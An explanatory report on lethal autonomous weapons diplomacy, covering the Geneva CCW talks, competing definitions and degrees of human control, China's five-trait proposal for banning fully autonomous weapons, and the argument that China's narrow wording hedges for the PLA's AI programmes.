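# China's Military AI Programmes and Its Diplomacy on Lethal Autonomous Weapons

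## Autonomous weapons, the Geneva talks and the Chinese military

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Since 2014 governments have discussed whether to ban or regulate them, mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), an arms treaty. China has said in these talks that it favours a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons. Meanwhile, its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are adding AI to their drones, sensors and command systems, using some technology from civilian companies. Analysts disagree about how the diplomacy relates to the weapons programmes. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an autonomous weapon and how much control over it a person must keep.

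### What makes a weapon autonomous

To carry out an attack, a person or machine must find an object, by eye or with a sensor such as a camera or radar; identify it, for example as a tank, a tractor or an ambulance; select it as the target; and engage it, usually by firing at it. Armed forces have long left some of these steps to machines. A heat-seeking missile steers itself, but few people would call it an autonomous weapon, because a pilot has already decided which aircraft to shoot down. The Geneva talks concern weapons in which software identifies, selects and engages targets.

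People operating a remote-controlled weapon decide what to attack, where and when. The crew of an armed drone may sit on another continent, but they watch the video, judge what they see and release the missile. An automatic weapon reacts to a fixed trigger. A landmine, for example, explodes under a certain weight, whether a soldier or a child steps on it. An autonomous weapon compares sensor data with a description of its targets and determines what to attack, where and when, within limits that people have set. An old example is Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects an enemy radar signal and then dives on the radar. Newer designs recognise vehicles or people in camera images.

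The line between automatic and autonomous weapons is not sharp, and the Harpy could fall on either side of it. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS is the CCW body that discusses autonomous weapons. In its *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), states noted that autonomy is a spectrum, that different functions of one weapon can have different degrees of it, and that a general threshold based on technical criteria alone would be hard to define.

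On 4 September 2026 the GGE nonetheless agreed on a working definition. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes it as covering a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by an operator. According to a United Nations transcript, the GGE's chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record that the group understood the definition to depend on what a system is capable of doing. The group had considered proposals to use a weapon's purpose or main function instead, but had not adopted them. On that reading, a weapon with an autonomous mode falls under the definition even if its crew normally approves every shot.

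In den Bosch also discussed weapons whose targets people choose in advance. If personnel pick out a particular enemy formation, they have determined a specific group of targets. If they specify only a class of targets, such as armoured vehicles, and let the weapon decide which ones to attack, it remains an autonomous weapon.

Sari sees a gap in the phrase about components "operating together". Earlier drafts used the term "functional integration", which would have excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. The chair told delegates that the new phrase means the same, but Sari doubts it. In a network of sensors, computers and launchers, one node may spot a target, a second confirm it and a third fire. The combination may change from one attack to the next, so nobody can say in advance exactly which equipment makes up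 the weapon.

The definition sets the scope of the negotiations but does not make the weapons that meet it illegal. China's proposal would ban only a small subset of these weapons, those with all five traits it lists.

### Degrees of human control

Military writers describe a person who must approve each attack as "in the loop", and one who watches and can step in as "on the loop". If the person does nothing, a weapon that needs approval holds its fire, while a supervised weapon goes ahead. Supervision therefore depends on the time, the information and the radio link that the supervisor has. Jamming can cut the link, and a large group of drones can attack faster than anyone can follow. Approval can also fail, because an operator who sees hundreds of suggested targets a day may come to accept them without much thought, a tendency known as automation bias.

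People can also exercise control before they launch a weapon. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft of the elements of an international instrument, states would limit the types of target, the length and area of the operation, and the number of attacks that a system could make on its own. They would make sure that someone could deactivate the system in time, or that it could destroy or disable itself. They would also make sure that machine learning during the mission could not significantly change the system's instructions without human intervention. A weapon that met all these conditions could still choose its own targets within the limits its commander had set.

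States still disagree about how much human control is enough. As the GGE was about to finish its work in September 2026, Turkey said that the references to control should not imply constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to the UN transcript. Days later, at a meeting whose UN transcript is titled *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia accepted human control as a principle but wanted each state to choose its form. Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control. China also asks for weapons to stay under human control. In *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako judges that China's formula of "appropriate" human involvement is closer to supervising weapons than to approving each attack.

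### How the Geneva talks work

States adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause needless suffering to soldiers or harm civilians indiscriminately. The treaty itself contains only general provisions, such as how to join and how to add new rules, while the bans and restrictions are in annexes called protocols. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a guide from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, lists five protocols, which cover weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war.

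Any party may propose a further protocol, but each protocol binds only the states that accept it. In July 2023 the convention had 126 parties, but only 109 had joined the protocol on blinding lasers and 97 the one on explosive remnants of war. Protocols also differ in the acts they forbid. UNODA cites the 1995 laser protocol as a case of states banning a weapon before anyone had used it. That protocol prohibits use and transfer, but not development or production, so a ban on the use but not the development of autonomous weapons would have a partial precedent in the CCW.

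The talks on autonomous weapons began with informal meetings and moved to the GGE in 2017. By 2019 the GGE had adopted eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies in full to such weapons. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023) compares the widely differing plans for the next step that states had put forward by 2022. Argentina, the Philippines and six other countries had drafted a complete new protocol with annual reporting on compliance, while the United States, Britain, Japan and three others had offered non-binding principles and good practices for each state to apply at home. In 2023 the CCW's parties gave the GGE a mandate acceptable to both camps, which was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The GGE spent 30 days of formal meetings on this between 2024 and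 2026, working from successive versions of the rolling text.

The GGE's mandate, set by the parties, requires it to do its work and adopt its reports by consensus. Consensus means that no state formally objects, so every government has a veto. By September 2026, 76 states supported opening negotiations on binding rules, 70 of them parties to the CCW and so a majority of its members, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Under the consensus rule, that majority could not outvote the rest to start negotiations. In the UN General Assembly, where states do vote, 156 backed a non-binding resolution in November 2025 calling for the elements to be completed, over the opposition of the United States and Russia.

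The consensus rule shapes texts as well as blocking them. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 states had joined the September consensus, but they had to accept deletions to reach it. Human Rights Watch found that certain states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on changes, and that the final version dropped references to the design and development of weapons and to ethical considerations. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. In Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, campaigners describe this as systematic abuse by heavily armed states and call for moving the subject to another forum.

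There is still a serious case for consensus, because a treaty that the main military powers refused to join would not restrict their weapons, and the CCW keeps those powers in the talks. When he presented the report, In den Bosch made a similar point, arguing that the CCW lets states with different security outlooks and technical abilities deal with one another directly. China's stated reason for preferring the CCW is that it includes the major powers. But consensus makes progress slow. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the CCW's review conference agreed in November 2026 on further talks and left open whether the result would be legally binding.

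The consensus rule also makes it hard to tell what a government wants. A state can stay silent about a clause it dislikes while another state blocks it, and can safely support a strong rule if it expects another state to veto it. China's statements in Geneva, like those of other states, are therefore weaker evidence of intent than they seem.

### What the law already requires

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs every weapon. Three of its duties matter most here. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to check the target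 and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the civilian harm would be excessive.

These duties are hard for a machine to meet. Software may reliably recognise a tank in open country and still fail to notice that the soldier beside it is wounded or trying to surrender. Proportionality requires weighing expected civilian harm against anticipated military advantage. No sensor measures either, so a commander has to make the judgement beforehand, and that judgement becomes more outdated the longer the weapon searches. The duty to call off an attack can be met only if a person or the system can notice that circumstances have changed and stop the weapon.

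The 2026 draft prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires. In a working paper that August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) said that this clause, together with proposed requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, put into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. States cut the references to those four qualities from the version they adopted in September.

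States agree that people are accountable for what a weapon does, and they affirmed in the GGE's 2018 report that this accountability cannot pass to machines. They disagree on whether existing law is enough to secure it. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that Russia and the United States have argued that it is. Other governments see a gap, because the law places its duties on states and individuals, and an autonomous weapon may make the link between an individual's decision and a death less direct.

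Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, also requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. China is bound by this duty as a party to the protocol, but each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the findings. According to the Lieber Institute article, China, like other major powers, discloses very little about its reviews. Outsiders can therefore seldom check whether a review took place, let alone whether it changed a weapon's design.

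### Who makes policy in China

The PLA consists of China's army, navy, air force and rocket force, and several supporting arms. It is the armed wing of the Communist Party and answers to the Party's leadership, not to the government ministries.

The Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, commands the PLA on the Party's behalf. It sets military strategy, and its departments oversee the development and purchase of weapons.

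The Foreign Ministry's arms control department prepares China's positions for disarmament talks, and Chinese diplomats present them in Geneva. Their statements to the GGE are official Chinese policy, but the ministry has no authority over the PLA and does not decide what the armed forces build.

"Intelligentized warfare" is the PLA's term for war in which AI shapes sensing, command and weapons. Chinese doctrine treats it as the stage after "informatized" warfare, which rests on digital networks, and China's 2019 defence white paper described it as on the horizon. The concept is much broader than weapons that choose their own targets, and includes software that sorts intelligence or suggests plans to a commander.

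Military-civil fusion is China's policy of using civilian technology, firms and universities to meet military needs, and military technology to meet civilian ones. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, and a Party commission that he chairs has directed it since 2017. The policy is especially important for AI because much of the relevant expertise is in companies and universities.

China calls for a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons but defines them so narrowly that few if any real weapons qualify. It said in 2018 that the ban should cover only their use, and the PLA continues to develop increasingly autonomous weapons. This can be read as hedging, with Chinese diplomats choosing wording that keeps the country's military options open while earning it credit and putting pressure on rivals. It can also be read as a consistent policy, in which China has stated openly which weapons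 it would give up and which it would keep, and is building the latter.

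## What China proposes to ban

China set out its position in four papers and one oral statement between December 2016 and August 2022, and the wording changed over that period. Commentators often say that China wants to ban the use of weapons with five particular traits. This summary combines a spoken answer from 2018 with a paper from 2022, and the two are less consistent than it suggests.

### A protocol first, then a definition

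At the CCW's Fifth Review Conference in December 2016, China argued that the parties had to define autonomous weapons before they could usefully discuss anything else about them (*The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review*, 2016). States had no agreed definition, and most denied that such weapons existed. China wanted the talks to settle how to measure autonomy, how autonomous weapons differ from automatic and remote-controlled ones, and what role people must play. It dismissed "human judgement" and "meaningful human control", two phrases then common in Geneva, as too vague.

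China doubted that an autonomous weapon could distinguish soldiers from civilians, and later in the same paper it stated flatly that such weapons could not do so effectively. It said they could not make proportionate decisions and that their use would make accountability difficult. It argued that national weapons reviews would not solve these problems because they vary from state to state and their results are not binding. China also expected the weapons to lower the cost of war and so make wars more frequent. The one advantage it mentioned was their suitability for missions under nuclear, biological or chemical threat.

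China concluded that the law had a gap, and it supported a legally binding protocol on "issues related to the use of LAWS", similar to the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. That wording could cover a total ban on use, a limit on where the weapons may be used, or merely a requirement that an operator be present. But it refers to use, and China did not propose anywhere in the paper to stop states from developing or building the weapons. Until states found a solution, China asked them to be cautious and, above all, to prevent indiscriminate use against civilians.

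In April 2018 China submitted a paper to the GGE that defined LAWS but did not propose a protocol. The paper listed five characteristics of LAWS: lethality, autonomy, impossibility of termination, indiscriminate effect and evolution. The analyst Elsa Kania (2018) noted this change in China's position in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. China now spoke of giving full consideration to how general legal norms apply, and it opposed any "prejudged outcome" that might impede the development of AI.

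In 2016 China had treated poor discrimination between targets as a danger of autonomous weapons in general, and so as a reason to regulate them. In 2018 it made indiscriminate killing part of the definition of LAWS, which meant that a weapon able to tell some targets from others was not a LAWS. Kania observed that a highly autonomous weapon would fall outside the definition if it could distinguish targets and people had even a limited part in its operation, as would one with a failsafe for shutting it down after a malfunction. She contrasted this with the PLA's 2011 dictionary of military terms, which defined an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. A weapon that met the dictionary's definition would therefore fall outside the one China's diplomats proposed.

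### The statement of 13 April 2018

The GGE met from 9 to 13 April 2018. On the last morning, China's delegation said it wanted to "negotiate and conclude" a new CCW protocol "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems" (quoted in Kania). Speaking the same day for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, Wareham welcomed China as one of four new supporters of a ban. She added that China had confirmed, in reply to the campaign's queries, that its call covered only use (*Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2018). Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018) stated in June that China supported banning use, "but not development or production". The campaign kept China on its list of 26 countries calling for a prohibition, marked with an asterisk.

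The evidence that China would ban only the use of these weapons is partly second-hand, because it depends on the campaign's account of China's answer to its question. There is little reason to doubt that account, since the campaign wanted as many supporters as possible and gained nothing by qualifying China's endorsement. It also reported the answer at the meeting, where Chinese diplomats could have corrected it. The statement itself mentions only use.

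It is less certain which weapons China meant, because the reported wording does not define "fully autonomous". Kania read the statement together with the paper from a few days earlier, which would limit the ban to weapons with all five traits. That is the natural reading, though the two texts differ on the basic question of whether states need a new protocol. The online essay *China's position on autonomous weapons* describes China as still endorsing a binding instrument in 2018, which fits the statement but, on Kania's account, not the paper.

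### The papers of 2021 and 2022

China's next major paper did not return to the ban. *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications*, issued by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs in December 2021, dealt with military AI as a whole, including autonomous weapons. It called on states to keep weapon systems under human control and to try to ensure that people could suspend them at any time. It also said states should treat humans as ultimately responsible, train operators, regulate military AI in tiers according to risk, and avoid the premature use of technologies that might have serious consequences.

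In the paper, the ministry also asked for more "self-restraint" in research and development. Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, presented it to the CCW's Sixth Review Conference and urged countries, especially great powers, to exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems, according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare, China tells UN weapons*. Such restraint leaves governments free to decide how much to build, and the ministry assumed that states would go on developing advanced weapons for legitimate defence. But the request did address development, which China had left out of the ban it proposed in 2018.

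China repeated the five traits in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). It put forward an unofficial English translation in July, and the UN issued the text on 9 August as document CCW/GGE.1/2022/WP.6. China argued for keeping the talks narrow because the technologies behind autonomous weapons also have civilian uses, so a broader discussion would bring in more concerns and disagreements and be less likely to produce a result. It wanted to concentrate on autonomous platforms that carry a lethal payload. In its view, the autonomy of a reconnaissance drone raised no humanitarian concern, even if the drone flew itself entirely, because it had no part in the killing.

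In 2022 China proposed sorting autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states would prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they would regulate. In 2018 a weapon had to have all five traits to count as a LAWS. Now the traits described only the unacceptable group, so a weapon that lacked one could still be an autonomous weapon in need of regulation. China added that the sorting would not prejudice the continuing discussion of how to define LAWS.

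### The five traits

**Lethality** means that the weapon has a sufficient lethal payload, such as an explosive charge, and the means to deliver it. China justified this requirement on the grounds that the CCW is not meant to prohibit all conventional weapons. Other states disagree about the importance of lethality. In an August 2020 survey of national positions, Human Rights Watch quoted Estonia's view that lethality is not a defining feature of any weapon system, autonomous or otherwise.

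**Autonomy** means the absence of human intervention and control during "the entire process of executing a ...". Whether a weapon meets this condition depends on when the task begins. If the task includes launch, no weapon meets it, because a person launches every weapon. If the task begins after launch, a weapon that operates without human intervention or control from then on would meet it, but one that pauses once for an operator's approval would not, even if it does everything else alone.

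**Impossibility for termination** means that there is no way to end the operation once the weapon has started. This overlaps with autonomy but is not the same. An artillery shell cannot be called back but has no autonomy, while a supervised weapon may complete a mission without intervention even though an operator could have stopped it. China did not explain how to treat a weapon whose stop command exists but fails, for example because the enemy is jamming the radio link. Because the text requires that there be "no way" to stop the weapon, one whose stop command works only some of the time would probably not meet this criterion.

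**Indiscriminate killing** means that the weapon carries out its mission of killing and maiming regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets. Poor accuracy alone falls well short of this definition. A weapon that searches for tanks and sometimes hits tractors does not meet it, because the weapon is designed to distinguish between targets.

**Evolution** means that the weapon learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its functions and capabilities beyond human expectations. Software that learns from data before deployment and stays fixed in the field lacks this trait, however capable it is. The condition is hard to test because engineers would have to show in advance that a weapon will do something they do not foresee. China acknowledged part of the difficulty when it encouraged states to work out more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution.

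Greece took a similar view. According to Human Rights Watch, it defined killer robots as weapons that can learn to perform critical functions on their own and whose mission no human can terminate after launch. The GGE on LAWS's *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) records that delegations at the April 2018 session discussed whether a "stop button" and self-learning should be defining characteristics. Some suggested leaving both questions for later. China's list differs by adding two conditions, indiscriminate killing and evolution beyond expectations.

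### One combination in 32

A weapon can have or lack each of the five traits, which gives 32 possible combinations. A ban that requires all five traits covers one of these combinations. A ban that required only lethality would cover 16, and each additional required trait would halve that number.

These figures count possible combinations of traits. They do not measure the share of real weapons the test would catch, because some combinations are common and others may never exist. A ban on any weapon with at least one trait would be too broad, since it would cover 31 combinations, including that of an ordinary rifle bullet, which is lethal and cannot be recalled. Any workable definition has to combine conditions. A more moderate rule might prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that have at least one of the other three traits, which would cover 7 combinations.

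Under a cumulative test, a manufacturer can also exempt a weapon from the ban by removing whichever trait is easiest to remove. Often that would be the impossibility of termination, since adding a radio receiver and a stop command would be enough, even if no one expected to use them in combat.

### A worked example

Suppose a unit launches a small armed drone over the countryside. The drone circles for an hour, compares its camera images with a stored description of armoured vehicles, and dives on the first match. No one approves the attack. In one version the unit can recall the drone, and in the other it cannot.

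| Trait | With a recall command | Without a recall command |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Present | Present |
| Autonomy | Arguable, since a person can still intervene | Present, if the task begins after launch |
| Impossibility for termination | Absent | Present |
| Indiscriminate killing | Absent, since it seeks only armoured vehicles | Absent, for the same reason |
| Evolution | Absent, since its software stays fixed | Absent, for the same reason |

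With the recall command, the drone lacks at least three of the traits China's ban requires. Without it, the drone lacks two, and the ban still would not apply. If the engineers then let the software learn in flight, so that it starts to recognise kinds of vehicle nobody had planned for, the drone has four traits but remains outside the ban as long as it selects some things to attack and leaves others alone. By contrast, the GGE on LAWS rolling text of December 2025 would count all these versions as autonomous weapons, because each can identify, select and engage a target without intervention.

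According to the chair's summary, delegates discussed a comparable case in April 2018, an underwater vessel then under development that carried torpedoes, a sonar and a copy of the ship registry. It would compare sonar readings with the registry to tell civilian ships from military ones, and would hold back or divert its torpedoes if it found a civilian ship. The delegates discussed it as a weapon that would increase compliance with humanitarian law. It would also fall outside China's list of traits, however little its crew supervised it, because it discriminates between targets.

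### Why the indiscriminate weapon is a poor target for a ban

Of the five conditions, indiscriminate killing narrows the proposal most, because humanitarian law already bans indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The chair's April 2018 summary includes the requirement that a weapon system be capable of distinction and proportionality. A device that kills regardless of its target would fail an honest weapons review in any country.

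Armed forces would also have little reason to want such a weapon. A weapon that attacks without regard to target endangers the troops who launched it and wastes ammunition on farm animals and empty lorries. If no one can stop it, it may go on killing after a ceasefire. If it also evolves beyond its designers' expectations, they can learn little from tests about how it will behave in battle. Kania thought that the PLA in particular would be wary of it, because the PLA's command culture favours centralised control and discourages giving even human subordinates much freedom.

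Indiscriminate weapons have some military value, since some forces have used them deliberately to terrorise a population or keep an enemy off certain ground. But soldiers who lay a minefield can mark it on a map and stay out of it, which is not possible with a mobile weapon that learns and does not respond to commands.

If the ban covers only the use of these weapons, in line with China's 2018 answer, it would add very little to the law, because using a weapon that kills regardless of target is already illegal. A treaty could still make the existing rule clearer and easier to invoke. A ban on developing, producing or storing the weapons would add more, since existing law covers those activities less fully.

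### Weapons that are neither acceptable nor unacceptable

China's 2022 paper sets demanding criteria for acceptable weapons. They may be highly autonomous but must be "always under human control". People must be able to use them in a secure, credible, reliable and manageable way and suspend them at any time. The weapons must also comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

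The drone without a recall command does not fit this description of an acceptable weapon, because nobody can suspend it. It also lacks two of the five traits of an unacceptable weapon, so it belongs to neither category, as would many other weapons. The five traits can be combined in 16 ways that include lethality, and only the combination of all five is unacceptable. A combination is acceptable only if a person has control, can stop the weapon and can rely on it to distinguish targets. At most two combinations meet those conditions, one with evolution and one without, which leaves at least 13 in neither category.

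China's proposal can be read in two ways when a weapon lacks one of the five listed traits but also fails the description of an acceptable weapon. Critics usually understand the proposal to accept every weapon that lacks a trait. On that reading, the requirement that people can suspend the weapon at any time describes good practice and excludes nothing. The description can also be read as a set of conditions, so that a weapon that fails them is not permissible even if states have not formally banned it. This second reading makes China's position considerably stricter than its five-part list implies, and it matches the ministry's 2021 call for people to be able to suspend weapons at any time.

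A weakness of the stricter reading is that no international body would apply it. China wrote that each country should decide on its own measures for acceptable weapons, and how to implement them, in light of its national situation. Internationally, countries would exchange case studies, hold workshops on scenarios and compare practices. China also wanted thorough training for the people who develop and use the weapons, and suggested that states might draw up ethical norms as a priority. It proposed no common standard for human control, so each state would decide for itself whether, for example, its drones needed a recall command. Nor did it propose reports or inspections through which governments could check one another.

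### Does China really require all five traits?

In its 2022 text, China wrote that the basic characteristics of unacceptable weapons should include, but are "not limited to", the five it lists. This complicates the cumulative reading. It could mean that other features might also make a weapon unacceptable, which would widen the ban, or that states might add more requirements, which would make it even narrower.

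In the paper's next paragraph, China links prohibition to weapons "with all of the five characteristics". It states that such weapons clearly pose grave humanitarian risks and that states could work towards prohibiting them, but it does not state that a weapon with only four must remain legal. A government that wanted to hold China to a broader ban could point to that omission.

The better reading is nevertheless that a weapon must have all five traits to fall under the proposed ban. China called them the basic characteristics of this group of weapons, which suggests that every member has them. In the same paper, it also warned against general prohibitions, arguing that autonomy at one stage of an attack need not have indiscriminate effects and that a broad ban might weaken legitimate defence. Gerald Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute in March 2026, also treats the traits as cumulative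 and finds that China kept the same threshold in its contributions through the GGE's 2025 sessions.

### Has China repeated the use-only limit?

In 2022 China spoke of a legal instrument "to prohibit such weapons systems". Taken literally, that covers the weapons themselves and so could extend to building and owning them. In 2018 China had proposed to ban only "the use" of fully autonomous weapons. But China also suggested following the example of the blinding-laser protocol, which points towards a narrower ban because it does not prohibit development or production.

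China's 2022 paper repeats that countries need to show more self-restraint in research and development, but it does so in the part on acceptable weapons and national regulation. The passage is therefore a recommendation about how to develop weapons that states may keep, and it would not oblige any government to close a programme.

China's main later texts do not repeat the use-only limit. Human Rights Watch noted in August 2020 that China had not explicitly repeated its call for a ban treaty since April 2018, and the 2021 position paper contains neither the call nor the limit. In October 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported negotiating a legally binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", after states had reached consensus on working characterisations and on the scope of the regulation. This does not settle whether the instrument would cover development as well as use,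 since that could be part of the scope still to be agreed. The following month, in its *Working paper* (2025) for the CCW's annual meeting, China wrote that both the "development and application" of military AI should serve peace and comply with international law, but it did not say what a ban should cover.

China has therefore neither restated the limit in these papers nor withdrawn it. Its delegation told campaigners in April 2018 that it supported a ban on use only. Any claim that this is still China's policy, or that China has since accepted a ban on development, is an inference from its silence. Other delegations could settle the matter by asking China the campaign's question again.

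### What a ban on use would permit

A use-only ban would prohibit a state from using a weapon in an attack, but the state could still research, test, manufacture and sell it, issue it to its forces and train them to operate it. Human Rights Watch records that Egypt proposed a broader ban in May 2014, covering acquisition, research and development, testing, deployment and transfer as well as use.

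There are respectable arguments for banning only the use of these weapons. A government that gives up a weapon entirely cannot respond in kind if an enemy breaks the treaty. Military research on autonomy also overlaps with work on civilian robots and vehicles, and China has objected to general prohibitions partly because they might undermine the right to use the technology peacefully. There is also a precedent in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of poison gas in war but not its possession. Several of its parties kept stocks of gas for decades.

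The drawback of a use-only ban is that a state with the weapons in store and crews trained to use them can break it with a single order. The temptation to do so will be greatest when the state is losing a war. Rivals who know this have reason to build the same weapons, so the ban may do little to slow an arms race.

A rule about use also takes effect late for weapons like those on China's list, because engineers have already decided whether anyone can stop the weapon and whether it can go on learning after launch. Delegations made this point in April 2018, noting that hardware and software must let an operator exercise control during the operation. A commander given a weapon with no stop command can decline to fire it but cannot add one on the battlefield.

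### Why development is hard to verify

Autonomy is harder to inspect than missiles or warheads, which can be counted and measured, because it is mostly a property of software. Two drones that look identical may differ only in whether the program waits for an operator's approval. An army could display the version that waits and keep an update that removes the pause. Several items on China's list present the same problem, since a few lines of code may disable a recall command or let a system keep learning in the field. Inspectors would need to read the software to rule this out, and then make sure that nobody changed it after they left.

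Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* relays the view of a commentator named Jin that military AI involves such sensitive secrets and capabilities that any international rules would be extremely difficult to verify and enforce. Each side also fears that its adversaries will break their commitments or benefit from its restraint without showing any themselves. Jin compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from mutual restraint but each has a reason to defect. Research programmes are even harder to judge, because the same work on image recognition or navigation may end up in a delivery robot or a munition.

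This is a reason to doubt that a development ban would work, but it only partly favours a ban on use. Unlike laboratory work, an attack leaves wreckage, casualties and witnesses. However, none of these can show whether a person approved the strike or could have called it off, and the state that carried it out can say that someone was in control. Delegations in April 2018 mentioned "record-ability" and "audit-ability" as aspects of accountability after use. A log of the weapon's decisions and its operator's commands could supply the missing evidence, if the weapon recorded one and the state agreed to hand it over.

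## The case that China is hedging

Several analysts believe that China drew its proposed ban narrowly on purpose. Elsa Kania made this argument in April 2018, four days after China's statement in Geneva, and again in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020). Gerald Mako reached a similar conclusion in two 2026 articles for the Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war at the US Military Academy. *Silver Tongued* (Ellis 2026), a master's thesis from Taiwan's National Chengchi University, called China's language an "intentional hedging strategy". Kania was more tentative: she wrote of "strategic ambiguity" and an "apparent preference for optionality", and offered her account of China's motives as something worth considering.

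Put together, their arguments run roughly as follows:

1. China's definition exempts the autonomous weapons that the PLA wants.
2. Supporting a ban on the few weapons it does cover costs China nothing.
3. That support earns China goodwill and puts pressure on democracies, whose publics care more about the issue.
4. These gains are the best explanation of the wording.

Outsiders can check, at least roughly, what China's wording covers, costs and earns. They have much less evidence about why China chose it.

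### Weapons the PLA can do without

The weapons China offered to give up have little appeal to any military. Kania found no military that seemed interested in a weapon its operators could not stop. She added that if a weapon keeps learning in the field, the enemy could manipulate what it learns.

The PLA has been asking industry for technology other than the weapons that fit China's definition of lethal autonomous weapons. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, looking at AI for command, communications, surveillance and targeting. Software that helps soldiers find the right target takes a weapon further from China's definition, which includes indiscriminate killing.

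Chinese military writers would also allow machines considerable autonomy. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a study by the American defence research centre CNA (unrelated to the broadcaster), reports that most of them expect people to remain in command of autonomous systems, especially at the strategic level, but to have only limited control of machines in tactical fighting. A drone swarm used this way might choose its own targets for much of a battle, and it would still fall outside the ban if it lacked any one of the five traits. In his March article for the Lieber Institute, Mako called China's stance "undeniably comfortable" and saw little risk in it for Beijing.

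China also ran little risk that other states would accept its offer. Wareham reports that at the April 2018 session, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States explicitly rejected any move to negotiate new law, and about two dozen other states, mostly European, saw no need for it yet. Since the GGE works by consensus, any one of them could have blocked negotiations.

The offer still carried some risk for China. Other governments can quote it back to China, and if negotiations did begin, many of them would press for a broader definition. China could veto that within the CCW but not in a forum that decides by majority vote, so the risk was low only as long as the talks stayed in the CCW.

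### Goodwill and pressure

China gained some goodwill at once. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) "warmly" welcomed it as a supporter on the day of its statement, along with Austria, Colombia and Djibouti. China was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council on the campaign's list, and the other four had rejected new law that week. *Behind Beijing's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, published by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, concluded that China had a similar motive for its 2021 paper on military AI and wanted to present itself as a responsible international player.

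Kania suggested that China might also be trying to put pressure on the militaries of the United States and other democracies, which are more sensitive to public opinion on the subject. The work of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots shows that such pressure reaches some governments more easily than others. In the months before the April session, by Wareham's account, the campaign wrote to South Korea's foreign minister, France's defence minister and Google. A group of 116 scientists wrote an open letter to Belgium. After researchers called for a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a defence AI centre with an arms manufacturer, the university's president said KAIST had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons. None of these efforts targeted a Chinese ministry, company or university. For the months after the session, the campaign planned press briefings and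 parliamentary hearings, and warned delegates to expect closer public scrutiny of their positions. China has no free press or independent parliament through which campaigners could do the same.

By the GGE's next session, that August, *Call growing for treaty to ban killer robots*, from the Philippine broadcaster PTV News, reported Wareham's view that growing support for a ban was putting pressure on the United States and others to join. But there is little sign that this pressure changed American policy, and in November 2025 the United States still opposed even a non-binding UN resolution on the subject.

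A narrow ban is also a poor way to embarrass a rival, because the fewer weapons it covers, the more easily the rival can accept it. The United States could probably have agreed to ban weapons with all five of China's traits without cancelling any programmes. China benefited only while Washington refused and the public did not look closely at the definition. The campaign did look closely, and reported the same day that the ban would cover only use.

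### The drone contest of 13 April 2018

On the day China called in Geneva for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, its air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania compared the two announcements and concluded that China's diplomatic commitment was unlikely to stop it from building such weapons.

The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) presented the contest in Beijing a month later. Ma Jun (2018) described the rules in *中国固定翼无人机集群再创记录 200架协同飞行*, a report for the Chinese newspaper Global Times. The organisers wanted to explore how armed forces might fight with intelligent swarms, so they required every drone to be fully autonomous, with no human intervention from take-off to landing. They also banned satellite navigation. The drones had to sense their surroundings, recognise objects and avoid one another unaided. Dozens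 of teams had entered the first contest, due in June.

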